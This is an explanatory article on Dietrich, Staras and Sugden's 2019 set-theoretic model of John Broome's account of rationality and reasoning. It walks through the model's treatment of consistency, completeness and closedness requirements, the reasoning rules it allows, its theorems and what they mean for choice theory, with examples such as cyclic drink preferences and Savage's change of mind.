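# Dietrich, Staras and Sugden's "A Broomean Model of Rationality and Reasoning"

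## Broome's question: can reasoning make a person rational?

*A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* is a 2019 paper by Franz Dietrich, Antonios Staras and Robert Sugden, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Dietrich works at the Paris School of Economics and the French research organisation CNRS; Staras and Sugden were at the University of East Anglia when they wrote it. The three turn an informal theory by the Oxford philosopher John Broome into a mathematical model, and use the model to work out how far a person can become rational by reasoning.

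Dietrich, Staras and Sugden give a mixed answer. Rationality sometimes requires a person to have a particular attitude given others she already holds. For example, if she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, she should prefer *a* to *c*. Reasoning can always supply the missing attitude. But reasoning alone can never rid her of conflicting attitudes, such as believing both a claim and its denial. And where rationality requires only that she hold at least one of several attitudes, such as some ranking of any two options, reasoning usually can't supply one without risking a new conflict.

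Broome set out the theory in his book *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). He recounts in his *Précis* (2016) of the book that it grew out of a puzzle in moral philosophy. People who believe they ought to do something often come to intend to do it, and Broome wanted to explain how. His answer was that they sometimes bring this about themselves, by reasoning. To defend that answer, he needed an account of reasoning as something a person does. Because reasoning clearly has to do with rationality, he also needed an account of rationality.

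The two accounts together raise the question of whether reasoning can make a person rational, which others had passed over. Broome complains in the book that writers on rationality seem to think they have "finished their job when they have described requirements of rationality". He suspects they assume that anyone who knows a requirement can meet it by reasoning. Dietrich and colleagues share this suspicion and treat the assumption as an open question.

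### Rationality as order in the mind

In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome treats rationality as a source of requirements, like the law, convention and morality. The law requires people to pay their taxes, convention requires them to shake hands with the right hand, and morality requires them to be kind to strangers. Rationality requires good order among a person's attitudes, such as her beliefs, intentions and preferences. Many philosophers would call this "formal" rationality, to distinguish it from "substantive" rationality, which depends on having sensible beliefs and aims. Someone with very strange attitudes can be formally rational, provided those attitudes fit together.

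Most of the requirements that matter here are *synchronic*, meaning that they govern attitudes a person holds at the same time. One of them is not to believe both *p* and not-*p*. Another, which Broome calls Enkrasia, is to intend to do what one believes one ought to do, where "ought" means ought all things considered. A third is the instrumental requirement, and Broome's wording of it shows how much care he takes over such things. It applies to a person who

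- intends an end *e*,
- believes that *m* is a means implied by *e*, in the sense that if *m* were not so, then because of that *e* would not be so, and
- believes that *m* is up to her, in the sense that if she did not now intend *m*, then because of that *m* would not be so.

Rationality requires of her that, if all this is true of her, she intends *m*.

Broome believes that requirements of rationality give people a reason to comply with them, but he admits in the *Précis* that he cannot show this, and he bases none of his arguments on it.

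A requirement with an "if" in it can have a wide or a narrow scope. Suppose a woman believes she ought to help a child across the street. On the wide-scope reading of Enkrasia, rationality requires of her that *if she believes she ought to help, she intends to help*. The requirement covers the whole conditional, so she can meet it either by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. On the narrow-scope reading, if she believes she ought to help, then rationality requires of her that *she intends to help*. This requirement covers only the intention, so while she has the belief, she can meet it only by intending to help. The difference is clearest when the belief is terrible. If a man believes he ought to burn down his neighbour's house, then on the narrow reading rationality requires him to intend arson. On the wide reading, it requires only that he not have the belief without the intention,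 and he would do well to drop the belief.

Broome thinks ordinary requirements of rationality have wide scope. The philosopher Niko Kolodny disputed this in papers from 2005 and 2007. Dietrich and colleagues take no side, and say that the main requirements in choice theory are synchronic and wide in scope anyway.

Two of the three requirements above involve intentions, and some philosophers have hoped to derive these two from requirements on belief alone, a view Michael Bratman calls cognitivism. Suppose that whoever intends an end believes she will achieve it, and that whoever lacks an intention believes she lacks it. Then a person who intends an end but not the means will have contradictory beliefs, and so will already violate the requirements on belief. Broome answers with a case adapted from Bratman. A man who always shops on Fridays learns in July that the shops will close on the last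 Friday of August, and he forms an intention to shop on the Thursday of that week. By early August he has forgotten this, and if asked he would say that he will shop on Friday as usual. But he still has the intention, and when the week comes he will remember, write his list on Wednesday evening and shop on Thursday. In the meantime he does not believe he has the intention, so he could fail to intend the means to it without having contradictory beliefs. A cognitivist can reply that the requirements of rationality apply only to intentions a person has correct beliefs about, but cognitivists put no such limit on the requirements on beliefs. If Broome is right, an account of how people become rational has to cover reasoning with intentions as well as with beliefs.

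### Reasoning as something a person does

Broome's usual example of reasoning is about platypuses. A woman believes that if platypuses lay eggs, they are not mammals. She then sees a platypus lay an egg and comes to believe that platypuses lay eggs. Together, the two beliefs cause her to believe that platypuses are not mammals. (The conclusion is false, but that is not a flaw in the reasoning.) Because processes other than reasoning can also cause a new belief, Broome adds two conditions for conscious reasoning. She must be conscious of the contents of her beliefs, which are the propositions about platypuses. And she must derive the new content from the old ones by applying a rule, in this case modus ponens (from *p* and *if p then q*, derive *q*).

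A reasoner need not be able to state the rule she follows, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. She also need not think about her beliefs, since a child can reason by modus ponens without having the concept of a belief. Here Broome disagrees with a popular view that all reasoning involves a higher-order normative belief, which is a belief about what one's own attitudes ought to be.

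Reasoning that ends in an intention brings a complication. A man intends to attend a conference and learns that he must register in advance, and so he comes to intend to register. The content of his intention is the proposition that he will attend. A mere prediction that he will attend has exactly the same content, but someone who reasons from the prediction may arrive somewhere else. So the rule has to take account of the type of attitude as well as its content. Broome therefore says that reasoning operates on *marked contents*, pairs of a proposition and an attitude type. The man's rule might be:

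from ⟨*p*; intention⟩ and ⟨if *p* then *q*; belief⟩, derive ⟨*q*; intention⟩.

When people reason in words, their language has to mark which attitude each sentence expresses. The indicative mood marks belief. Intention is harder to mark, because in English "I shall attend the conference" can express either a plan or a forecast. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, a later paper that builds on the 2019 model, treat "shall" as the marker of intention. For preference they use "rather", which Broome had suggested and credited to Jonathan Dancy. A person can say to herself, "Rather bike than walk. Rather walk than drive. So, rather bike than drive." This matters because transitivity of preference is a central axiom of choice theory, and Broome's account can bear on it only if people can reason with preferences.

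Such reasoning *with* attitudes is easy to confuse with reasoning *about* them. Dietrich and Staras illustrate the difference with taxes. A woman who thinks "I ought to pay taxes. So, I shall pay taxes" starts from a belief and forms an intention. If she instead thinks "I believe I ought to pay taxes. So, I intend to pay taxes", she draws a conclusion about her own mind, as an observer might. She ends up believing that she has the intention, but she may not have it. The inference is also invalid, because if she believes she ought to pay but does not yet intend to, its premise is true and its conclusion false. This is the case that matters here, since people often reason with their attitudes to put them in order, and reasoning about them in this way works for a person whose attitudes are already in order.

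In Broome's account, a person can reason by following an incorrect rule. Someone who derives *p* from *q* and *if p then q* commits a fallacy, but he is still reasoning, because the conclusion seems right to him in light of the rule he follows. In the *Précis*, Broome ties the correctness of reasoning to basing permissions, which specify when a person may hold one attitude on the basis of others. Rationality permits someone to believe *q* on the basis of believing *p* and *if p then q*, so reasoning by modus ponens is correct. Since these are permissions, a person does nothing wrong by not carrying out a piece of correct reasoning. Dietrich and colleagues set correctness aside and allow any rule into their model. So when they find that reasoning cannot meet a requirement, the cause is not a shortage of correct rules.

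### Why reasoning cannot end in an absence

Every piece of reasoning above adds an attitude. Broome holds that reasoning cannot remove an attitude, and much of what Dietrich and colleagues later prove depends on this thesis.

Suppose a man believes both that the climate is warming and that it is not. To resolve the contradiction, he has to lose at least one of these beliefs. Broome considers the following attempt to do so by reasoning, which Drucker (2021) discusses at length in *Reasoning Beyond Belief (Acquisition)*: "The climate is warming. So, I don't believe the climate is not warming." The second sentence expresses a new belief, that he does not believe the climate is not warming. Forming this belief does not remove the old one, so the new belief is false. He might conclude instead that he *ought* not to believe that the climate is not warming, but that would also add a belief and leave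 the contradiction in place. Broome adds that neither conclusion would come from correct reasoning.

The thesis fits the rest of Broome's account. To reason is to bring marked contents to mind and derive another from them, and a missing belief has no content to bring to mind and no type to mark it with. For the same reason, it seems that reasoning cannot *start* from an absence, as it would if someone formed an intention because she did not have one yet. Broome is less explicit about this case, but Dietrich and colleagues think it fair to read him as excluding it. A person can notice that she lacks an intention and reason from there, but she is then reasoning from a belief about her lack. She might not have had that belief, since people lack many attitudes without thinking about it.

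Broome defends the thesis with some caution. The part of his case about finding a suitable sentence is only as strong as the assumption that reasoning has to run in sentences. He says in the *Précis* that he does not assume this, though he sees a case for it. Drucker thinks that English does have suitable sentences. The other part of the case, that an absence gives the mind nothing to operate on, does not depend on language. It seems to me the harder of the two to answer for anyone who accepts Broome's picture of reasoning as an operation on contents.

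Broome says that automatic processes will normally prevent people from having contradictory beliefs. A woman who looks out and sees sunshine stops believing that it is raining, without having to do anything. Since losing the belief is not an act of hers, it does not support the idea that people *make themselves* rational by reasoning. Enkrasia has wide scope, so the woman at the kerb could satisfy it either by forming the intention to help or by losing the belief that she ought to, but by reasoning alone she can only form the intention.

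### Why economists should care

Choice theorists describe a rational agent with axioms. For example, her preferences are transitive, and they are complete, meaning that she ranks any two options or is indifferent between them. Choice theorists rarely ask how she came to have such preferences. Dietrich and colleagues mention David Lewis as an important exception, because in his theory of common knowledge (1969) he traced what people know about one another's knowledge to particular modes of reasoning.

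Dietrich, Staras and Sugden think rational-choice theory's silence about reasoning is a problem whether its axioms are meant as description or as advice. If the axioms describe real people, they call for a psychological explanation, because some mental process must make people systematically rational. If the axioms are advice, they seem to fall under the principle that "ought" implies "can". Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its canonical statement in 1954, said that he would mainly use its axioms "to police my own decision for consistency", which would have little point if he could not correct an inconsistent decision. Neither argument quite shows that the process has to be reasoning. The first requires only some mental process, and in the second Dietrich, Staras and Sugden themselves write that rationality is achievable "presumably" through reasoning.

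Broome's question is a bigger problem for behavioural economists, because they do appeal to reasoning. They have found many cases in which a person regularly chooses differently between what look like the same two options, depending on the setting. A common diagnosis is that the person reasoned badly or did not reason at all, and advocates of "nudging", the policy of steering people's choices by arranging the settings in which they choose, increasingly rely on it. The diagnosis makes sense only if good reasoning would have produced consistent preferences. Many in the field divide the mind into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and they often assume that System 2 can produce fully rational preferences and beliefs without describing the steps. Dietrich and colleagues offer their model as a description of those steps.

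Broome's theory had made little impression on social scientists by 2019. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden attribute this partly to its lack of formulas and partly to Broome's pursuit of two inquiries at once. The structural inquiry is about what requirements and reasoning are, and whether reasoning can satisfy requirements. The substantive inquiry is about which requirements are really requirements of rationality and which rules are correct, and Broome's answers to it are often tentative. Dietrich and colleagues take up only the structural inquiry, so an economist who rejects Enkrasia or wants to add her own axiom can still use their model.

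## How the 2019 model represents minds, requirements and reasoning

The model uses only elementary set theory. Dietrich and colleagues represent a person's mind at a given time as a set of attitudes and a requirement as a set of such minds. Reasoning is a process that adds attitudes to a mind.

### Attitudes and constitutions

The model starts with a set *L* of things a person can have attitudes towards, which philosophers may think of as propositions and economists as options or events. A second set, *A*, contains the types of attitude, such as belief (*bel*), intention (*int*), strict preference (≻) and indifference (∼). Each type has a number of places. Belief has one, because a person believes a single thing, while preference has two, because she prefers one thing to another. Each type also has a domain, the part of *L* that attitudes of this type can be about. For example, the players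 in a game have preferences about outcomes but intentions only about their own actions.

An attitude is a tuple (*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *a*), where *a* is a type with *n* places and *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ belong to its domain. So (*it rains*, *bel*) is the belief that it rains, and (*tea*, *coffee*, ≻) is a preference for tea over coffee. These are Broome's marked contents in another notation, with the type as the marker. *M* is the set of all possible attitudes, and a person's *constitution* *C* is the set of those she holds:

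*C* ⊆ *M*.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) explain in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that a person's constitution contains every attitude she has formed and could call to mind, and that her conscious attitudes at any moment are probably a small part of it.

Every subset of *M* counts as a constitution, even *M* itself, where the agent believes, intends and prefers everything. The model has to allow this because it is meant to represent irrational minds too. It can also represent attitudes that come in degrees. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2023), in *Abstract rationality*, treat each degree of belief as a separate type of attitude, so believing to degree 0.8 that it rains is a single attitude.

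Dietrich and colleagues leave open what propositions are, but they think modelling them as sentences is closer to Broome than modelling them as sets of possible worlds, as many economists would. If propositions are sets of worlds, any two logically equivalent claims, such as "if it is raining, the match is off" and "if the match is on, it is dry", are the same proposition, so nobody could believe one without the other. Real people can fail to notice such an equivalence.

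### Requirements and theories of rationality

A requirement *R* is the set of constitutions that satisfy it. For a given proposition *p*, Enkrasia is the set

*R* = {*C* : if (*obligatorily p*, *bel*) ∈ *C*, then (*p*, *int*) ∈ *C*}.

This set contains all the constitutions with both the belief and the intention, and all those without the belief. The notation therefore builds in the wide scope that Broome gives to such requirements. Each *p* has its own set, and "Enkrasia" in the ordinary sense is the whole family of these sets, which Dietrich and colleagues call a schema.

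So far nothing makes a requirement a requirement *of rationality*. For that the model needs a theory of rationality, *T*, which is the set of constitutions that count as fully rational. *R* is a requirement of *T* when

*T* ⊆ *R*,

that is, when every fully rational constitution satisfies *R*.

Dietrich and colleagues define a theory as a set *T* of constitutions, although a list of requirements might seem more natural. They have two objections to using a list. A complete list would be enormous and mostly artificial, since for any two requirements *R* and *R*′ it would also have to include "*R* and *R*′" and "*R* or *R*′". And if any list counted as a theory, some theories would require a thing without requiring what logically follows from it. In practice people still start from a short list of axioms. *T* is then the set of constitutions that satisfy all the axioms, and it determines what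 else rationality requires. Two different lists of axioms can give the same *T*.

### Three types of requirement

Whether reasoning can satisfy a requirement will turn out to depend on its form, so Dietrich and colleagues sort requirements into types.

A *consistency requirement* is a requirement not to hold all the attitudes in some non-empty set *F*, the forbidden set:

*R* = {*C* : *F* ⊈ *C*}.

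Non-contradiction is an example, with *F* = {(*p*, *bel*), (*not p*, *bel*)}.

A *completeness requirement* is a requirement to hold at least one attitude from some non-empty set *U*, the unavoidable set:

*R* = {*C* : *C* ∩ *U* ≠ ∅}.

When *U* = {(*p*, *bel*), (*not p*, *bel*)}, this requires her to have an opinion about *p* by holding at least one of the two attitudes. Non-contradiction applies to the same two attitudes but allows her to hold at most one.

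A *closedness requirement* is a requirement to hold a conclusion attitude *c* if one holds all the premise attitudes in a set *P*:

*R* = {*C* : if *P* ⊆ *C*, then *c* ∈ *C*}.

Modus ponens, Enkrasia and the instrumental requirement are all of this type. For modus ponens, *P* = {(*p*, *bel*), (*if p then q*, *bel*)} and *c* = (*q*, *bel*). Broome's own versions of all three have an extra premise, which makes *P* larger but doesn't change the type of the requirement. In his version of modus ponens, for instance, the agent must also care whether *q*.

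The types of requirement differ in how a person who violates one could come to satisfy it. She has to lose an attitude to satisfy a consistency requirement and gain one to satisfy a completeness requirement. To satisfy a closedness requirement, she can either gain the conclusion or lose a premise. The types overlap only when a requirement is to hold a particular attitude *m*, whatever else she holds. Such a requirement is both a completeness requirement with *U* = {*m*} and a closedness requirement with no premises.

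### The axioms of choice theory

To apply the model to economics, Dietrich and colleagues restate the standard theory of choice under certainty as requirements on a mind. A person can choose one option from a set *X*. She has preferences and indifferences between options, a belief that some set *Y* ⊆ *X* contains exactly the options open to her (the feasible set), and an intention to choose some option.

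| Axiom | Requirement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Transitivity | If she prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, she prefers *x* to *z*. The same holds with indifference throughout. If one premise is a preference and the other an indifference, she prefers *x* to *z*. | Closedness |
| R2 Asymmetry of preference | She does not prefer both *x* to *y* and *y* to *x*. | Consistency |
| R3 Symmetry of indifference | If she is indifferent between *x* and *y*, she is indifferent between *y* and *x*. | Closedness |
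| R4 Exclusiveness | She does not both prefer *x* to *y* and feel indifferent between them. | Consistency |
| R5 Preference completeness | She prefers *x* to *y*, or prefers *y* to *x*, or is indifferent between them. | Completeness |
| R6 No conflicting feasibility beliefs | She does not believe of two different sets that each is the feasible set. | Consistency |
| R7 No conflicting intentions | She does not intend two different options. | Consistency |
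| R8 Economic enkrasia | If she believes *Y* is the feasible set and ranks the options in *Z* ⊆ *Y* top, she intends some option in *Z*. | Closedness if *Z* has one member, otherwise none of the three |

The model treats preference and indifference as separate attitudes, so a person can violate R2, R3 or R4, and the theory has to state them as requirements. Economics textbooks usually start from a single relation of weak preference ("at least as good as") and define strict preference and indifference from it, which makes all three true by definition. Dietrich and colleagues think weak preference is an artificial attitude, a mathematical stand-in for "prefers or is indifferent".

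The axioms also imply requirements that are not on the list, such as acyclicity, which forbids preferences that run in a circle. If she prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, then R1 requires her to prefer *x* to *z* as well, but R2 forbids preferring both *x* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Acyclicity is a consistency requirement, unlike transitivity. If she prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* but has no attitude about *x* and *z*, she violates transitivity but not acyclicity.

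In R8, ranking the options in *Z* top means preferring each of them to every feasible option outside *Z* and being indifferent between any two of them. The axiom is a counterpart of ordinary Enkrasia in which the intention depends on preferences instead of a belief about what one ought to do. Dietrich and colleagues write that it belongs to none of the three types, but by their own definitions this is true only when options tie. If tea alone is at the top, R8 requires someone with certain other attitudes to intend tea, which is a closedness requirement. If tea and coffee tie, she must intend one or the other, but neither in particular.

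### One form for every requirement

All these requirements, ties included, have the general form "if all of *P*, then at least one of *U*":

*R* = {*C* : if *P* ⊆ *C*, then *C* ∩ *U* ≠ ∅},

where *P* and *U* are not both empty. Dietrich and colleagues call these *unified requirements*. If *P* is empty, the result is a completeness requirement. If *U* has a single member, it is a closedness requirement. And if *U* is empty, she can never hold "at least one of *U*", so she must not hold all of *P*, which is a consistency requirement.

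Their Theorem 5 states that every theory of rationality is an intersection of unified requirements, so for any theory *T*, some collection of these requirements is satisfied by exactly the constitutions in *T*. For each irrational constitution *C*, the proof uses the requirement not to have exactly *C*. This is equivalent to requiring that if a person has every attitude in *C*, she also has at least one attitude outside *C*, which is a unified requirement. Together, these requirements exclude every irrational constitution and no rational one.

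For example, suppose the only possible attitudes are believing *p* and believing not-*p*, and that a rational person holds exactly one of them. The two irrational constitutions are then the empty one and the one with both beliefs. Excluding the first gives the requirement to hold at least one of the beliefs, and excluding the second gives the requirement not to hold both.

In larger cases the proof produces a vast number of requirements, each about one complete state of mind, and nobody would propose these as axioms. The theorem is useful because it shows that the typology has no gaps, so any theory can be broken down into requirements of a form that Dietrich and colleagues can study.

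### Rules that only add

A *reasoning rule* is a pair *r* = (*P*, *c*) of a set of premise attitudes and a conclusion attitude. If a person holds all the premises, the rule applies and she gains the conclusion. Otherwise nothing changes. In symbols, the revision of *C* through *r* is

*C*|*r* = *C* ∪ {*c*} if *P* ⊆ *C*, and *C*|*r* = *C* if not.

Each rule concerns particular attitudes, so modus ponens, like Enkrasia, is a schema. Dietrich and Staras point out that real people may instead follow broad rules with placeholders. People can reach the same conclusions either way, because a broad rule leads to the same attitudes as all its instances together.

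The rules a person follows make up her *reasoning system* *S*. She applies them until none would add anything new, and the result is the revision of *C* through *S*, written *C*|*S*. Formally, *C*|*S* is the smallest constitution that contains *C* and is closed under *S*, meaning that it contains the conclusion of any rule in *S* whose premises it contains. The order in which she applies the rules does not affect the result. Reasoning only adds attitudes, so a rule that applies now will still apply later.

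This depends on two restrictions from Broome's account of explicit reasoning: no rule removes an attitude, and no rule has the absence of an attitude as a premise. Dietrich and colleagues advise readers who use "reasoning" more broadly to read it as "explicit reasoning" throughout.

The best-known formal model of belief change, AGM, has no such restrictions. It is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who gave it its classic form in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it has three operations. *Expansion* adds a belief, along with whatever follows from it, and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes a belief. *Revision* adds a belief and removes others where necessary for consistency. The standard way to revise by *p* is to contract by not-*p* and then expand by *p*.

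Suppose a man believes that a shop is open and that it closes on Sundays, and then learns that today is Sunday. In AGM he comes to believe that it is Sunday and gives up at least one of the other two beliefs. Logic alone does not determine which, so AGM includes a selection function that represents which beliefs are most worth keeping. In the Broomean model he can reason from "It is Sunday" and "The shop closes on Sundays" to "The shop is closed". But he still believes that the shop is open, and further reasoning cannot remove that belief.

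The models also address different questions. AGM describes how someone responds to new information. It normally assumes that her beliefs already include all their logical consequences. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this assumption by interpreting her beliefs as those she is *committed* to, whether or not she has formed them. In the Broomean model, no new information arrives during reasoning, and a person reasons by forming attitudes that follow from those she already has. The fact that beliefs can be removed in AGM therefore doesn't show that people can remove them by reasoning, because AGM specifies which beliefs a person should end up with, while Broome asks how she reaches them.

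### Tea, coffee and water

A small example shows the parts of the model working together. A woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and she believes that all three are available. With *X* = {*tea*, *coffee*, *water*}, her constitution is

*C* = {(*tea*, *coffee*, ≻), (*coffee*, *water*, ≻), (*X*, *bel*)}.

Her reasoning system *S* contains two rules:

- *r*₁ = ({(*tea*, *coffee*, ≻), (*coffee*, *water*, ≻)}, (*tea*, *water*, ≻))
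- *r*₂ = ({(*X*, *bel*), (*tea*, *coffee*, ≻), (*tea*, *water*, ≻)}, (*tea*, *int*))

At first only *r*₁ applies, because she does not yet prefer tea to water. She thinks, "Rather tea than coffee. Rather coffee than water. So, rather tea than water." This gives her the last premise of *r*₂, and she concludes, "So, I shall have tea." Neither rule can now add anything, so she has reached *C*|*S*, which contains her three original attitudes, the new preference and the intention. It satisfies all of R1 to R8, provided that R5 applies only to pairs of different options. (Read literally, R5 also requires her to be indifferent between tea and tea.)

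At the start she violated transitivity but not economic enkrasia, because she had no attitude about tea and water and so did not yet rank tea top. Applying *r*₁ made her satisfy transitivity, but she now ranked tea top without intending it, so she violated R8 until she applied *r*₂. Because a step of reasoning can repair one fault and create another, Dietrich and colleagues judge a reasoning system by the state its reasoning finally reaches.

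### Two tests of a reasoning system

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden ask two things of a good reasoning system. First, it should achieve many of the theory's requirements. *S* *achieves* a requirement *R* if *C*|*S* satisfies *R* for every constitution *C*. The tea drinker's two rules achieve the transitivity requirement that runs from tea through coffee to water. They do not achieve the reverse requirement, because someone who prefers water to coffee and coffee to tea would not derive a preference for water over tea from them. To achieve R1 in full, she would need rules covering every set of three options.

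On its own, this test is too easy to pass. A person who followed every possible rule would end up with every possible attitude, and would thereby satisfy all closedness and completeness requirements. So the second test is that reasoning should never make a consistent constitution inconsistent. A constitution is *consistent* if some rational constitution contains it:

there is a *C*′ ∈ *T* with *C* ⊆ *C*′.

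A constitution is consistent if it is rational or could become rational just by gaining attitudes. The tea drinker's original constitution was consistent because she only lacked attitudes that rationality required. A reasoning system *S* *preserves consistency* if, whenever a constitution *C* is consistent, so is *C*|*S*, the constitution that results from reasoning with *S*.

Suppose that, along with her three original attitudes, the woman already intends to have coffee. She violates none of the listed consistency axioms (R2, R4, R6 and R7), but her attitudes are still inconsistent. Any rational constitution containing them would have to include a preference for tea over water, by R1, and so an intention to have tea, by R8. But R7 rules out intending to have both tea and coffee. Her four attitudes are therefore the forbidden set of a consistency requirement that follows from the axioms but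 is not one of them. Dietrich and colleagues show that a constitution is consistent exactly when it satisfies all the theory's consistency requirements, including derived ones like this. If she now applies her two rules, she will intend to have both tea and coffee. The rules do not fail the second test, because her constitution was already inconsistent.

### What the model leaves out

The model takes a person's rules as given. Dietrich and colleagues stress in their paper on Savage that accepting a requirement is different from having a rule that achieves it. A person who hears that a certain rule would make her more rational may believe it, but this only adds a belief to *C*. Her system *S* stays the same unless the rule's conclusions also come to seem right to her. The model also doesn't represent slips in reasoning. Someone who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853 has made a mistake by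 his own standards, but *C*|*S* is what he would reach if he applied all his rules correctly with as much time as he needed.

The model's largest omission is an account of which rules are correct. The second test cannot supply one, because it rejects some sensible rules and accepts some absurd ones. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Beyond Belief*, give this as an ordinary piece of reasoning: "Doctors recommend resting. So, I shall rest." But a person might believe that doctors recommend resting and already intend not to rest. If rationality permits that combination but forbids conflicting intentions, the rule fails the test, because adding the intention to rest makes a consistent constitution inconsistent. The test also accepts a rule by which people who prefer both tea to coffee and coffee to tea form an intention to drink water. That rule applies only to people whose preferences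 are already inconsistent, so it can never make a consistent constitution inconsistent.

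## What the theorems prove, and what follows for choice theory

Dietrich and colleagues prove one theorem for each type of requirement, starting with closedness requirements. These have the same form as reasoning rules, since both lead from premises *P* to a conclusion *c*.

### Reasoning can supply a missing attitude

Theorem 1 states that for any theory of rationality *T*, some reasoning system achieves every closedness requirement of *T* and preserves consistency.

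To prove it, Dietrich and colleagues turn each closedness requirement of *T* into a rule in the system *S*. If *T* requires a person who holds all of *P* to hold *c*, *S* contains the rule (*P*, *c*). They then check *S* against the two tests.

*S* achieves the requirements because a person who has finished reasoning has drawn every conclusion for which she has the premises, so if she now holds all of *P*, she also holds *c*.

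To see that *S* preserves consistency, suppose *C* is consistent, so that some rational constitution *C*′ contains it. Because *C*′ is rational, it satisfies every closedness requirement of *T* and is therefore closed under *S*. *C*|*S* is the smallest constitution that contains *C* and is closed under *S*, so *C*|*S* ⊆ *C*′. Since *C*′ is rational, *C*|*S* is consistent too.

In other words, *S* adds only attitudes that the person would have in every rational constitution she could reach by gaining attitudes. The woman who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and believes that all three are available, forms a preference for tea over water and an intention to have tea. She could not become rational by gaining attitudes unless she gained both.

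The system in the proof is far too large for a real person. Suppose the woman also prefers water to juice. *S* contains a rule that takes her straight from her three preferences to preferring tea to juice. With only the ordinary rules for transitivity, she would need two steps, first to tea over water and then to tea over juice. Dietrich and colleagues see a trade-off, because someone who has internalised more rules can reach some conclusions faster but has more to store.

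### Starting from an inconsistent mind

Theorem 1 has an odd consequence for people whose attitudes are already inconsistent. It follows from the definitions, though Dietrich and colleagues do not discuss it.

Suppose the woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and also water to tea. No rational person has all three preferences, so every constitution in *T* satisfies the requirement that anyone who has them intends to drink water. In the model, this is enough to make it a requirement of rationality. The same is true if we replace "intends to drink water" with "intends to drink coffee", "believes that only juice is available" or any other attitude in *M*. So a system that achieves *every* closedness requirement must take this woman to *M*, the constitution that contains every possible attitude.

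The argument works for any inconsistent constitution and any system that achieves all the closedness requirements, including the slimmer systems that Dietrich and colleagues consider psychologically more natural. Similarly, in classical logic every claim follows from a contradiction.

None of this refutes Theorem 1, because a system can preserve consistency regardless of what it does to people who are already inconsistent. But it makes satisfying "every closedness requirement" look like the wrong goal, since a person whose preferences about drinks form a single cycle would be better off without most of these rules.

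One could instead count only closedness requirements with consistent premises, and the same proof would still work. If the woman with circular preferences believes that all three drinks are available, she then comes to prefer each drink to both of the others and to intend all three. This is still a bad result, but she doesn't become indifferent between tea and coffee. Contradictory beliefs, however, can still lead to any belief at all. Someone who believes both *p* and not-*p* can reason from *p* to "*p* or *q*", and then from "*p* or *q*" and not-*p* to *q*, and each step has consistent premises.

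### Broome's puzzle about permissions

Requirements of rationality are synchronic (they concern a person's attitudes at one time), while the permissions that regulate reasoning are diachronic (they concern how a person moves from some attitudes to others over time). Each requirement seems to have a corresponding permission, but in *Synchronic requirements and diachronic permissions* (2015) Broome found no systematic relation between the two. He was therefore puzzled that people who reason as they are permitted to should systematically end up satisfying requirements.

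Theorem 1 solves part of this puzzle. It guarantees that for closedness requirements, there are always rules by which people could reason their way to satisfying them, and that following one rule does not prevent the others from working. But Dietrich and colleagues obtain the rules by copying them from the requirements. Broome needs rules that rationality permits people to follow, and the theorem does not show that the copied rules are correct in this sense. Some surely aren't, such as the rule by which a woman reasons from a circle of preferences to an intention to drink water.

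### Reasoning cannot break a circle

Theorem 2 states that no reasoning system achieves any consistency requirement. The proof takes one step. Let *F* be the forbidden set, and take a person who holds every attitude in *F*. Reasoning removes nothing, so afterwards she still holds every attitude in *F*:

*F* ⊆ *C* ⊆ *C*|*S*.

For the woman with circular preferences, *F* contains her three preferences. If she applies the transitivity rule to the first two, she will prefer tea to water. But she still prefers water to tea, so she now violates asymmetry as well as acyclicity. Applying further rules can only add to these violations.

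Economists often argue that such preferences cost money. The philosopher Daniel Hausman sets out this "money pump" argument in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*. Suppose the woman starts with a glass of water. She should be willing to pay a small fee to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for water. She then has a glass of water again, but has paid three fees. She may realise this and conclude that she ought to give up one of the preferences, but in Broome's account this only gives her a new belief.

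Broome claimed that correct reasoning cannot make a person give up an attitude. Theorem 2 extends this claim to every rule in the model, correct or not. But the proof relies solely on the assumption that rules only add attitudes, so the theorem gives no independent support to that assumption. The theorem also doesn't imply that people who reason will be inconsistent, since someone who starts out consistent and follows a system like the one in Theorem 1 will stay consistent.

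### How reasoning might still help

People do lose conflicting attitudes, which Broome attributes to automatic processes. Dietrich and colleagues think reasoning can trigger these processes, and they suggest three ways it could do so. All three could apply to the man who has worked out that a shop is closed today but still believes it is open.

- **Removing the grounds.** He may have believed that the shop was open only because he had no belief that it was closed. Now that he has one, the old belief has lost its basis and may disappear. Coming to believe that he *ought* not to hold the old belief might have the same effect.
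- **Blocking renewal.** Some attitudes expire unless something refreshes them. His belief that the shop is open may lapse because his new belief stops him from renewing it.
- **Crowding out.** Some psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people form consciously, from implicit ones, which they have without ever having actively formed them. In a model by Timothy Wilson, Samuel Lindsey and Tonya Schooler (2000), an explicit attitude can sometimes displace an implicit one that conflicts with it. If the man believed out of habit that the shop was open, his explicit belief that it is closed may push the habitual one out.

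In each case he reasons his way to a new attitude, and then something he does not control removes the old one. Dietrich and colleagues cite psychological research only for crowding out, and offer the other two as plausible suggestions. They also don't explain what ensures that the old attitude is removed rather than the new one. The man might instead lose his new belief that the shop is closed, because he is used to finding it open.

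Leonard Savage's change of mind about a pair of choices shows how incomplete the removal can be. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) retell the story in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In the first choice, Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate his own axioms. He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets and saw that only eleven of the tickets made any difference in either choice. Both choices came down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error.

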